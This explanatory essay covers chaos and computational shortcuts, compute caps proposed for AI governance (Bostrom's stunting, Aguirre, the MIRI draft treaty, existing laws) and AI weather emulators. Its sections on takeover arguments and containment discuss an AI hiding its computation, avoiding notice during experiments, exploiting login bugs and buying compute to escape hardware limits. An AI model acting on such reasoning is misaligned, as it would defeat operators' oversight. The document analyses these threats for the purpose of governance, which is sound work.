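Chaos and irreducibility can each occur without the other, though they are easy to confuse. Take a number between 0 and 1, and at each step multiply it by ten and drop the whole-number part, so that 0.31415 becomes 0.1415. Any error grows tenfold per step, which makes the process chaotic. Yet it has an exact shortcut, because the value after 1,000 steps can be read from the digits after the thousandth decimal place. A forecaster who knows only the first 20 digits can say nothing about the value after 20 steps, however fast the computer. Measuring the starting number ten times more precisely extends the forecast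 by one step.

A user can specify Rule 110's starting row exactly, so there is no measurement error to grow, but computing each step still takes work. Some systems, such as three bodies in motion, are both sensitive to small errors and laborious to compute. Wolfram says his network failed to predict the three bodies' paths mainly because the paths are complex, rather than because of this sensitivity.

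Heninger and Johnson concede that the statistics of relatively simple chaotic systems are often predictable. In the decimal example, each digit turns up a tenth of the time in the long run for almost every starting number. A user who needs only averages, or a realistic sample of typical behaviour, does not need an exact forecast. Predictable statistics may also allow *coarse-graining*, in which a model keeps the large or slow features of a system and averages or drops the rest. This sometimes fails because the statistics change unpredictably, or because the system can settle into several kinds of behaviour depending on how it starts. Even then, some regularities may survive, such as how a turbulent fluid distributes its energy among large and small eddies.

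So the ceiling is low for questions about particular events far in the future, and may be much higher for questions about averages. Heninger and Johnson think that chaos in the brain probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable, which would make people harder to manipulate. They have evidence of chaos in single neurons and small networks, but leave open how far it affects the whole brain. Manipulation also may not need much foresight, because a persuader can adjust the message in response to how people react.

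### Facts that computation cannot supply

A forecaster can also fail because it lacks a simple fact. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* (2023), by a pseudonymous computer scientist, gives the example of a person who says they have three siblings, the first male and the second female. No intelligence could work out the sex of the third from that statement, but the family's photographs might show it.

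Similar gaps appear in engineering. A physicist might know exactly how pure silicon behaves and still be unable to predict the properties of a particular block because nobody has measured its impurities. Security relies on such gaps. A random password of ten lower-case letters and digits is one of about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ possibilities, and studying its owner's habits doesn't narrow them down, though it may help a great deal with a password the owner chose.

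*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* distinguishes what data could reveal in principle from what a reasoner can work out in practice. It disputes Yudkowsky's remark that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would think of general relativity by the third frame. The essay argues that three frames probably do not contain enough information, and that even if they did, the reasoner would have to take many intermediate steps and could skip some only by reusing knowledge from elsewhere. Adults multiply large numbers quickly partly because they memorised a multiplication table in childhood. An emulator saves work in much the same way, by using regularities stored during training.

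Commenters on the essay replied that approximate answers are often good enough. One pointed to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself to play chess and Go at a superhuman level from the rules alone. AlphaZero is a good counterexample to the idea that learning must be slow or must start from human knowledge. It is a weaker reply to the problem of missing information, because the program had the complete rules of chess, while nobody has a complete description of a block of silicon.

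### From approximation to visible experiments

One argument against a sudden AI takeover combines several of these barriers in six steps:

1. An AI has finite computation, and less to spare if it must hide what it is doing.
2. It can finish many calculations in physics and chemistry only by approximating, which introduces errors.
3. The difficulty of these calculations varies by many orders of magnitude, so success with one is little evidence of success with another.
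4. The AI also lacks facts about the particular materials, machines and people it has to deal with.
5. Many ambitious plans will therefore need extensive experiments.
6. Experiments take time, go wrong and may attract attention, which gives people a chance to intervene.

Proponents of this view apply it to scenarios in which an AI's untested technology has to work almost on the first try. They think at least one stage would very likely need trial and error.

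How much this limits an AI depends on whether it can try again. A plan with ten stages, each with a 90% chance of working, succeeds about 35% of the time. If the AI can repeat each failed stage once, with the same chance of success, the figure rises to about 90%. Retrying takes extra time, and somebody may notice the failure.

Critics reply that a goal may be achievable even if one model of the task includes an intractable calculation. *10 quick takes about AGI* makes this objection to the claim that a single "incomputable" step defeats a whole plan. Attackers who cannot break a cipher can steal the key, as in Gwern's examples, or sometimes work it out from small differences in how long the hardware takes to run the cipher. Likewise, an AI that cannot guess a password might find a bug in the login software. The word "incomputable" is also misleading, since computer scientists normally use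 it for problems that no algorithm can solve, even with unlimited time.

Sceptics fairly answer that anyone can say a superintelligence would think of something else, even when the goal is impossible, so the reply does not establish that a workable plan exists. But ruling out one plan does not rule out the others. The sceptics' argument is stronger when people can list all the routes open to an AI, which is easier for a contained system than for one with internet access.

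The need for experiments is also a matter of degree. One participant in the discussion under *10 quick takes about AGI* notes that machine learning already greatly reduces the number of experiments needed in drug development and materials science, and asks how low the number has to go. Another welcomes the remaining difficulty, because harder plans are easier to control. Both points could hold. An AI that needs ten trials where human researchers need a thousand has a large advantage, but if it is contained, its operators still have to agree to run them.

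## The view that compute caps can hold AI capabilities down

If some calculations have no shortcut, limiting an AI system's hardware should limit what it can do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed a version of this idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he used the term "stunting" for handicapping a system to keep it under control. John Danaher's summary of the relevant chapter for IEET, a technology think tank, gives the examples of running the AI on slow hardware, reducing its memory, and limiting the data it can process.

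Bostrom thought stunting poses a dilemma. A heavily stunted AI is just another piece of dumb software, while a lightly stunted one may be clever enough to overcome its handicap. He also worried that limiting an AI's data might not limit what it knows. An AI given only facts about peptide chemistry might still learn about other subjects, because those facts may have implications its developers missed. It might also work some things out by deduction alone.

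*Superintelligence 13*, an online reading-group guide to the chapter, raises the further problem that an AI's abilities will probably be at different levels. A slower processor slows all of them, so a speed that makes the system safe at one task might make it useless at another. The guide also notes that stunting only buys time, since somebody less careful can build an unrestricted rival. But a controlled AI might help people reach a more stable situation in the meantime.

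In *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) suggest stunting an AI by limiting it to the speed of a human brain, for which they cite an upper estimate of 10¹⁷ operations per second. They also consider more than 10 gigabytes of storage unsafe, because the AI could keep a copy of Wikipedia. The storage limit illustrates Bostrom's dilemma, since it would rule out today's leading language models, whose weights alone take up far more than 10 gigabytes.

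Trazzi and Yampolskiy concede that hardware limits are not enough. A system that thinks at human speed could still think much better than a human, and it might upgrade its own hardware or buy computing power online. Containment defends against upgrades and purchases but does not limit how well the system thinks.

### Aguirre's caps on total operations and speed

Aguirre's proposal in *Keep the Future Human* applies to all AI systems worldwide, contained or not. He would limit the total computation behind any AI output to 10²⁷ FLOP and a system's operating speed to 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Developers would have to report their figures once a system reached 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

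These limits are high. Aguirre equates 10¹⁸ FLOP/s with roughly 1,000 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, so his speed limit allows about 100,000 of them. That limit is also 1,000 times the brain estimate that Trazzi and Yampolskiy cite. If each step of a system's work depended on everything before it, a system running at that speed would reach the total cap of 10²⁷ operations in about 116 days, or sooner once its training was counted.

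Aguirre's main reason for limiting computation is that training very large neural networks is the only known way to build powerful general AI. People can copy and alter software at almost no cost, but the necessary hardware is expensive and hard to make. A single company, TSMC, makes most of the relevant chips, using machines that only ASML can supply. Aguirre therefore thinks governments could check compliance through a handful of large companies, without monitoring ordinary computer users. He calls total computation a "very imperfect" proxy for capability, but one that inspectors can measure and verify.

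When Aguirre proposed a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, nobody had used that much compute to train a model. He wants the caps to prevent a runaway to superintelligence, but doubts they would keep less extreme AI from disrupting society unless governments set them quite low. For such systems he relies on safety regulation and strict liability, which would make developers responsible for harm even if nobody proved them at fault. Liability would be heaviest for systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous.

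He admits several drawbacks. As chips get faster, smaller clusters and perhaps even single processors would reach the limits, so the rules would affect more people. Better algorithms might make a lower cap necessary, or make the amount of computation "largely irrelevant". He also expects objections about privacy and surveillance. He answers that a cap would still provide valuable time, even if it became harder to maintain. How much time depends largely on how quickly algorithms improve.

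### A lower cap, with limits on research

MIRI has proposed a much stricter cap. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousandth of Aguirre's cap. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would not need approval.

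By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Many are free to download, so Scher and colleagues see no practical way to stop people from using them. They would instead limit further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP, to prevent large improvements.

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Nobody knows how much training is dangerous either, so they chose a cautious figure, slightly below the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art in August 2025. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, also proposed a ban above 10²⁴ FLOP, with regulation from 10²¹. His treaty provides for lowering both thresholds over time, as developers learn to do more with less computation.

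The MIRI draft would also require anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s to keep it at a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would be affected. Scher and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Someone could therefore carry out a small training run in secret, but one large enough to be banned would be impractically slow.

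A compute cap depends on finding the larger clusters. Scher and colleagues expect that governments could easily locate data centres with 100,000 chips, and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and think that finding clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. They disagree with Aguirre about controls built into chips. He thinks existing chips could support a first version, whereas they want inspectors on site until the technology is more secure.

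Existing AI services could continue at monitored sites, because the draft mainly restricts training. Scher and colleagues say this is safe only if the restrictions begin before anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe when run, or could automate much of AI research. They judged that the models of August 2025 were not obviously capable of either. That judgement is now harder to rely on, because *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a report suggesting that AI has dramatically accelerated development at the AI company Anthropic. If existing models can do useful AI research, people could still use them to look for better algorithms during a ban on large training runs.

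The draft therefore restricts research as well as hardware. Scher and colleagues reason that AI improves through both computation and better algorithms, so limiting one would leave the other free to advance. They have three worries:

- Steady progress reduces the computation needed for a given ability, by about two-thirds a year on the estimate they use, and could eventually make consumer computers dangerous.
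- A sudden advance could have the same effect with much less warning.
- An alternative to today's neural networks might need far less hardware from the start.

Even people who favour very strict hardware limits concede that those limits won't hold AI capabilities down by themselves. Sixteen H100s, the cluster size they would permit, perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, roughly a sixth of the upper estimate for the brain. The comparison is crude, but it suggests that software as efficient as a brain might need only a small cluster to match one.

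Research is also harder to monitor than hardware. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to the most advanced work. They propose monitoring research through interviews, embedded auditors and whistleblower protections. They acknowledge that a few people developing a different kind of AI on ordinary computers would be much harder to detect than a large project.

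Most work on learned emulators could continue, because the draft encourages research on specific applications such as climate modelling, drug discovery and materials science. The draft's training limits would still apply to this work unless officials granted an exemption. But the draft defines a training run as computation that adjusts an AI's parameters, which seems to exclude the simulations that produce training examples. Developers could therefore train an emulator on the output of a huge amount of simulation and stay below the threshold.

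### What existing laws require

The main AI laws with compute thresholds use them to decide which developers have extra duties, not to cap compute. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must then assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds at 10²⁶ operations.

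AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California and New York laws, along with one in Illinois, as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers. Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026) notes that current law sets no safety standard that a leading model must meet before release. A company could train a model with 10²⁸ FLOP and comply with SB 53 if it did the required reporting. *Beyond Training* (2026) adds that none of the threshold regimes it compares imposes duties based on inference compute.

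| Law or proposal | Duties or monitoring begin above | Ban applies above |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | No ban |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | No ban |
| Miotti | 10²¹ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² FLOP, or 16 H100-equivalents | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Aguirre | 10²⁵ FLOP, or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 10²⁷ FLOP, or 10²⁰ FLOP/s |

Late in 2026, some American politicians began to propose limits on AI. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom recommended giving California the power to shut down dangerous models in an emergency and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs its own successor without human input. Stan's *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (2026) describes a federal bill planned by Representative Ro Khanna that would ban self-improving AI until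 federal safeguards exist.

The proposal closest to a compute cap is the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which State Senator Josh Becker introduced in California on 7 December. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the bill would limit the share of computing power that the largest AI companies can devote to recursive self-improvement. Companies would also have to wait before using a new model internally to train others. The state's emergency services office would review both limits every three months. Becker said the bill would apply to the five companies moving fastest, but did not name them.

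The bill limits the share of computing power a company can use for self-improvement, not its total operations. If a company doubles its computing power, it can also double the amount it uses for self-improvement, unless officials reduce the percentage. Evaluators would also have to decide which work counts as self-improvement, which they don't have to do when they only count operations. However, the bill does target self-improvement, which might make a fixed cap on operations obsolete.

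### Compute as a proxy for risk

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker (2024) argues that compute is a poor guide to danger. She calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and argues that people overestimate how well they can predict what a model can do at a given scale. She also criticises a US executive order, since rescinded, that set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. No model in use at the time had reached it, so she thinks the order relied on beliefs about future models and neglected the harms of existing ones.

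The proposed caps are further evidence of this uncertainty. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Only four specify thresholds, and their bans begin at levels ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. This thousandfold range partly reflects different aims, but it would probably be narrower if anyone knew how much computation was dangerous.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists several ways to make a model more capable without much more training. Fine-tuning, or further training for a particular purpose, typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute. In distillation, developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation resembles training an emulator on a simulation, because the new model benefits from computation already done. A cap that counts each training run separately would miss that earlier computation,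 while Aguirre's total should include it.

Developers can also let a model use more computation when it answers. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this could make a model below a training threshold as powerful as those above it. The gains have limits, since a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times the usual inference compute might be unable to use most of it. This problem is more serious for the legal thresholds and the MIRI draft than for Aguirre's caps, which cover inference.

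A fixed threshold also applies to more and more models as large training runs become common. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median projection of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10²⁶. Regulators might want to raise the threshold to keep their workload manageable, even though better algorithms are a reason to lower it. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer that draws on Hooker's essay, suggests changing thresholds over time or using other measures alongside them. The European Commission can already revise the EU's threshold without full parliamentary approval, according to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025).

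Defenders of thresholds accept that compute is an imperfect measure, but argue that the alternatives are harder to use. In *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, Heim and Koessler (2024) consider it the best current measure for identifying models that deserve scrutiny, because regulators can quantify it early in development and outsiders can verify it. They see capability tests as a supplement. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that the most advanced language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute, even though smaller models sometimes outperform larger ones.

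This argument supports thresholds that trigger scrutiny better than it supports caps. A scrutiny threshold that catches a harmless model gives its developer some unnecessary paperwork, whereas a cap at the same level would prevent the model from being built. If a dangerous model needs less compute than the cap allows, the cap doesn't stop it.

According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a training threshold is effective only if advanced models require large clusters that authorities can monitor and models below the threshold are not dangerous. The first condition is easier to meet because compute is easy to measure, though developers might evade monitoring by spreading a training run across many small clusters. Authorities could respond by limiting the memory or size of unmonitored clusters, but this would require more intrusive monitoring.

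Measurement does little to secure the second condition. Regulators can allow for uncertainty by setting a cap far below the level they think is dangerous, but a lower cap also rules out more of the useful systems, which is Bostrom's dilemma. The MIRI draft partly avoids this by letting people keep their existing models and by allowing exemptions for activities such as medical technology. But each exemption requires officials to judge what a system will be able to do, a judgement that a compute cap was supposed to make unnecessary.

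## Weather: when can fine detail be left out?

Weather forecasting is the most thoroughly tested case of emulators replacing brute-force simulation, because forecasters can check every prediction within days. AI forecasts are often more accurate than conventional ones, perhaps partly because the networks skip most of the calculation.

### Learning from 40 years of weather

Most AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reanalysis from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). ERA5 reconstructs the state of the whole atmosphere at each hour, on a grid with points about 31 kilometres apart. Pangu-Weather, a network from the Chinese company Huawei, uses five quantities at 13 heights and four more at the surface, on a slightly finer grid of about a million points. It therefore represents each state of the atmosphere with about 72 million numbers.

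The network learns to turn one such state into the state 6 to 24 hours later. Forty years of data at six-hour intervals provide about 58,000 examples. The early models were deterministic, meaning they make a single forecast from each starting state. Developers usually train them to minimise the average error, which Beucler and colleagues explain can blur the forecasts. If a storm might pass either north or south of a city, a sharp forecast that puts it on the wrong side incurs two penalties, one for the storm it predicted and one for the storm it missed. A blurred average of the two possibilities scores better. Probabilistic models avoid much of this blurring by using random numbers to produce many different forecasts, known as an *ensemble*.

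Nearly all these networks still need a conventional system to estimate the current state of the atmosphere. Weather centres make this estimate by combining new observations with a physics model's recent forecast. A contained AI system could run a weather emulator on modest hardware, but it could not forecast next week's weather unless its operators kept supplying fresh estimates.

### Where the saving comes from

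Training a weather emulator takes little computation by the standards of AI policy. *AICON* (Göcke, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) describes the model that the German weather service has used operationally since March 2026. The model forecasts on a 13-kilometre grid in three-hour steps. The training runs listed in the paper took about 2,900 hours of Nvidia A100 time, or 15 days on one machine with eight of the chips. An A100 performs at most about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so the training used no more than about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is below the 10²² FLOP at which MIRI's draft treaty would start to require approval. This estimate excludes the computation for the reanalysis behind the training data and for any experiments the developers discarded.

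Reported speed-ups vary widely. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) cites speed-ups of 10,000 to 100,000 times over conventional weather models. The climate emulator ACE2 is about 130 times faster than the physics model it imitates and uses roughly 700 times less energy per simulated year. Much of the difference probably comes from the baseline. ACE2 and the model it imitates have similar grids, whereas operational weather models have finer grids than most competing networks.

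Hardware can also distort the comparison, because networks run on GPUs and many physics models still run on ordinary processors. For their comparison of climate models, Beucler and colleagues therefore chose only physics models that programmers have adapted for GPUs. They set two of these against two emulators and two hybrids, which combine physical equations with learned parts. For each they calculated

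normalised speed = (simulated years per day × variables × vertical levels) / number of chips

Normalised speed gives a model credit for calculating more quantities. Across all six models, it was roughly proportional to (Δx)²Δt, where Δx is the grid spacing and Δt the time step. If two models have 100-kilometre grids, but one advances 15 minutes at a time and the other six hours, the rule predicts that the second will be 24 times faster, even if it is no more efficient at each calculation.

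The rule describes how much time an emulator saves by leaving out detail, but not why its forecast can still be accurate. A conventional model that ignored thunderstorms, for example, would get the large-scale weather wrong.

### How chaos limits a forecast

Any explanation has to account for chaos. While an error in the starting state is small, it grows roughly exponentially at a rate λ, called the Lyapunov exponent. The forecast remains useful until the error reaches the largest size that the user can tolerate, which happens after a time

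T = (1/λ) ln(tolerated error / initial error)

Suppose errors double every two days, which makes λ about 0.35 per day. If the starting error is 0.1°C and the largest tolerable error is 3.2°C, the error can double five times, so the forecast is useful for ten days. Each tenfold improvement in how precisely the starting state is measured adds about 6.6 days.

Computing speed does not appear in the formula. A faster computer cannot make up for information that the measurements lack, but it can help indirectly, by reducing the model's own errors or by getting a better starting estimate from the same observations. It can also run a larger ensemble, which gives better estimates of how likely each outcome is.

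The formula suggests that sufficiently precise measurements could extend a forecast to any date. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that this may be false for a system like the atmosphere, in which motions of many sizes interact. Small motions change faster than large ones, so errors in them grow faster and then spread to larger motions. To see why this matters, suppose an error takes five days to spread from medium-sized motions to the largest ones. It takes three days to reach the medium-sized motions from those half as large, and 60% as long again for each further halving. An error that starts at a very small scale then reaches the largest motions after

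5 + 3 + 1.8 + 1.08 + … days

The sum never exceeds 12.5 days, however many terms it has. Removing errors at smaller and smaller scales extends the forecast by less and less, and even perfect knowledge of everything larger than a gnat would not extend it beyond that limit.

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, reserve the term "butterfly effect" for Lorenz's stronger version, in which errors grow faster the smaller they are at the start. People often use the term more loosely for any sensitivity to small errors. Physics models of the atmosphere show the stronger effect. When researchers add tiny disturbances to the starting state of an AI model, the resulting forecasts move apart much more slowly than in a physics model.

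Chen and colleagues looked for the effect in four probabilistic models, using forecasts from a single date in June 2021. In all four, errors spread from small scales to large ones, but the models reproduced the rapid early growth of small errors poorly. NeuralGCM, the only hybrid, failed most clearly. The other three began with so much small-scale spread that it had little room to grow, so this was a weak test of them.

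### Predicting the past

To investigate the missing butterfly effect, Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained a "backcasting" network for each forecasting network. They used the same design and data but swapped the inputs and outputs, so that the network learned to estimate yesterday's weather from today's.

This ought to be practically impossible. Friction and mixing continually smooth out small differences in the atmosphere, much as heat spreads along a metal bar until a hot spot disappears. Running the equations backwards amplifies small differences instead, so tiny errors grow extremely fast, and fastest at the smallest scales. Even in a simple chaotic system of three equations that Lorenz published in 1963, errors grow about 16 times faster backwards than forwards.

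The networks could predict past weather as well as future weather, though not as far. Meteorologists usually call a forecast skilful while its predicted departures from normal conditions have a correlation above 0.6 with the actual ones. By that standard, a network trained on the ERA5 reanalysis with 24-hour steps was skilful for 9.1 days into the future and 6.5 days into the past. Networks trained on PlaSim, a simplified climate model, showed the same pattern, so the way reanalyses incorporate observations does not explain it.

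They suspected that coarse-graining was the cause. ERA5 omits motions smaller than its grid can represent, and a network with a 24-hour step skips what happens within the day. Together, these omissions remove the fast, small-scale processes in which errors grow most quickly and smoothing is strongest. The remaining dynamics are closer to reversible, and small errors in them grow slowly.

Nobody has complete data on the real atmosphere, so the researchers tested the idea on a simplified model, the two-scale Lorenz 96 system. It has eight slow variables, which represent large-scale weather, and 256 fast variables, which represent small-scale processes. Each slow variable interacts with 32 fast ones. An ordinary solver calculates all 264 variables in steps equivalent to about 36 minutes of weather.

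The researchers trained 12 networks, half to forecast and half to backcast. Some received all 264 variables and others only the slow ones. Their time steps were 1, 5 or 10 times the solver's, and the longest was equivalent to six hours. All 12 had the same number and size of hidden layers, and all trained on nine million examples to minimise squared error.

Networks given only the slow variables at six-hour intervals behaved like AI weather models, with accurate forecasts, skilful backcasts and no butterfly effect. Networks given every variable at 36-minute intervals behaved much more like the true system, in that small errors grew rapidly and backcasts blew up, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse. All the networks were trained to minimise the same kind of error, so the results count against the idea that training for a low average error removes the butterfly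 effect.

The measured growth rates show roughly how much difference coarse-graining makes. The table converts them to weather days and applies the horizon formula to an error that can grow a thousandfold before the forecast becomes useless.

| | λ (per day) | Time to grow 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| True Lorenz 96 system | 4.4 | 1.6 days |
| Network with all variables, 36-minute steps | 5.4 | 1.3 days |
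| Network with slow variables only, six-hour steps | 0.56 | 12.3 days |

These times are only illustrative, because the rates apply to very small errors. In the true system, growth slows once the errors in the fast variables reach their maximum size.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues then tested Pangu-Weather, which Huawei released as four separate networks with steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. They ran each network continuously. As the step shrank from 24 hours to 1, the time for which forecasts stayed skilful fell from 9.3 days to 2.0, and small disturbances began to grow rapidly, somewhat as they do in a physics model.

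### Why less detail can help

Slow error growth alone doesn't make a forecast accurate. A network that always predicted the long-run average would have no error growth, but it would also have no skill. The network must also learn how the processes it leaves out affect the ones it keeps. For example, large-scale weather depends on how much heat a region's thunderstorms release, but much less on the position of each gust inside them. Conventional models estimate such effects with separate formulas, which are a major source of error. Hassanzadeh and colleagues argue that a network learns the average effect from the data without calculating the fast processes, and so avoids their rapid error growth.

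Coarse-graining may help explain why AI weather forecasting succeeded. According to a 1994 estimate, forecasting by finding a past day almost identical to today and seeing what happened next would require about 10³⁰ years of records. Coarse-graining makes the task easier because the network needs to match only the large-scale features. Neural networks also fit a smooth rule to all the examples instead of relying on the nearest match, and can apply what they learn from a storm in one region to similar storms elsewhere.

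However, the sevenfold difference has another possible cause. The networks with complete data had to predict 264 numbers instead of eight, and were less accurate from the first step. After that single 36-minute step, their average error in the slow variables was nearly as large as the coarse networks' error after six hours. A perfect network with complete data and an exact starting state would make perfect forecasts. The experiment therefore shows only that networks of the kind people can train today may do better without fine detail, not that detail is harmful in principle.

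Pangu-Weather's decline is open to a similar objection. A nine-day forecast takes nine passes of the 24-hour network but 216 passes of the one-hour network, and each pass adds some error. The one-hour version can also become unrealistic near the poles, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues say that separating this instability from genuine learned behaviour needs further study. The Lorenz 96 results weaken this objection somewhat. When a network received only the slow variables, shortening its step from six hours to 36 minutes barely changed its error growth rate, so more frequent steps alone did not restore the butterfly effect.

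The researchers don't claim that the one-hour network has the true butterfly effect, because ERA5 is itself heavily coarse-grained. For the same reason, they could not test how finer spatial detail would affect a network trained on real weather. They note that their measures of skill mainly reflect accuracy at large scales, and they warn that a missing process may matter for other purposes, such as judging a forecast's uncertainty or simulating a changing climate.

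AICON's developers had to choose between large-scale accuracy and fine detail. They trained a version with a 52-kilometre grid to forecast 24 hours ahead in eight steps, correcting it on the whole sequence. In a one-month test, it had smaller errors than the German weather service's physics model for most measurements above the surface in the northern hemisphere and the tropics. But this training weakened features smaller than about 1,000 kilometres. To keep these features, the developers gave the operational version a 13-kilometre grid and trained it only on single three-hour steps. It did better than the physics model on most surface measurements in the first few days, but worse on surface pressure after about the second day. Because the two versions differ in both grid and training, comparing them cannot show how much each contributed to the difference in results.

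The adequate model that needs the least compute may also be the most accurate one anyone can build, which matters for compute caps. An AI system forecasting next week's large-scale weather gains nothing from a computer big enough to track every gust if a smaller calculation already captures the gusts' combined effect. Whether it does depends on what the user wants to know, and extreme weather is the obvious place to look for exceptions.

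### Record-breaking weather

Early studies of extremes favoured physics-based models. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics model. It defined a record as a value beyond anything in the historical data for that place and time of year. According to Physics World, the data for 2020 alone included 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. HRES forecast the records better than the AI models, which underestimated how often records occurred and how extreme they were. Zhongwei Zhang says in the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes* that the AI models behave "as if they had an implicit ceiling" set by their training data from 1979 to 2017.

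Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, reached the opposite conclusion for heat. They examined forecasts up to five days ahead over land in 2022, using ensembles instead of single forecasts. They compared two AI models, GenCast and Google's WeatherNext 2, with ECMWF's physics ensemble. A record counted as missed if it was hotter than every forecast in the ensemble. They also tested the physics ensemble after a simple statistical correction, since weather services rarely use its raw output.

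| Forecast | Records missed | Records observed per 100 forecast | Improvement in accuracy over raw physics ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw physics ensemble | 39–45% | 148 | – |
| Corrected physics ensemble | 9–16% | 72 | 14% |
| GenCast | 11–21% | about 95 | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 97 | 24% |

The last two columns are for forecasts three days ahead, and the accuracy score is based on the squared error of the forecast probabilities. The correction eliminated most of the misses, so the raw ensemble's main fault was biased forecasts that were too similar to one another. But the corrected ensemble predicted too many records, whereas the AI ensembles missed few records without overpredicting them.

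Wessel and colleagues disagree with Zhang and colleagues partly because the two studies tested different kinds of forecast. Suppose tomorrow's temperature in a city is equally likely to be 36°C or 42°C, and the local record is 40°C. A deterministic network that minimises squared error will forecast 39°C, so it will never predict a record in this situation, even though the chance of one is 50%. HRES produces one physically possible outcome, which will be 42°C about half the time. A good ensemble contains both temperatures and gives each a 50% probability. Wessel and colleagues therefore argue that comparing HRES with a deterministic network confuses the type of forecast with its quality.

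Another reason is that Zhang and colleagues scored forecasts only for records that actually occurred. This ignores false alarms, so a forecaster who predicted a record every day would never miss one. In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), with Zhongwei Zhang an author of both studies, scored the same forecasts from HRES and three deterministic AI models in several ways. HRES tended to do best when they counted only observed records, but the AI models generally did better when false alarms also counted. The AI models' errors were mostly missed records, while those of HRES were mostly false alarms.

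No scoring method is neutral. One of those that favoured AI can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a comparable miss, which rewards caution in forecasting extremes. An emergency planner might prefer the opposite weighting. Biegert and colleagues also found that the models differed mainly in *miscalibration*, meaning that they predicted extremes too rarely or too often, and less in their ability to tell which situations were likely to produce extremes. A user can often correct miscalibration easily, as the corrected physics ensemble shows.

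The AI advantage on heat also depends on which data the forecasts are checked against. Wessel and colleagues first used ECMWF's operational estimates of the weather, which the two AI models had used in training. When they used ERA5 instead, the results were mixed, and the physics ensemble was better on some measures. For 2022, ERA5 contains 622,799 records and the operational estimates contain 795,818, but only 317,268 are in both. The researchers then checked against 5,778 weather stations, where every system missed at least half the records. The AI ensembles missed 50–52% and the raw physics ensemble missed 62–63%, a much smaller AI lead than in the main results.

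*Beyond the record* (2026) also finds that probabilistic AI systems outperform leading physics-based ones for most variables and lead times examined, even for events that break local records. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) covers 178 tropical cyclones and finds that two operational AI models outperformed the physics ensemble by a larger margin near the cyclones than over the whole globe. Zhang's "implicit ceiling" therefore describes probabilistic models poorly when the record is local.

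### Storms and climates outside the training data

A local record may still fall within the range of the network's training data. London set a record of 40°C in July 2022, but ERA5 contains plenty of hotter days elsewhere. A stricter test is to remove a whole class of events from the training data.

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this question on FourCastNet, an AI weather model. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but so rare that the training data contain no example. They trained one version on all the ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015, and others on the same data with Category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones removed, either everywhere or only in the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. They tested every version on Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

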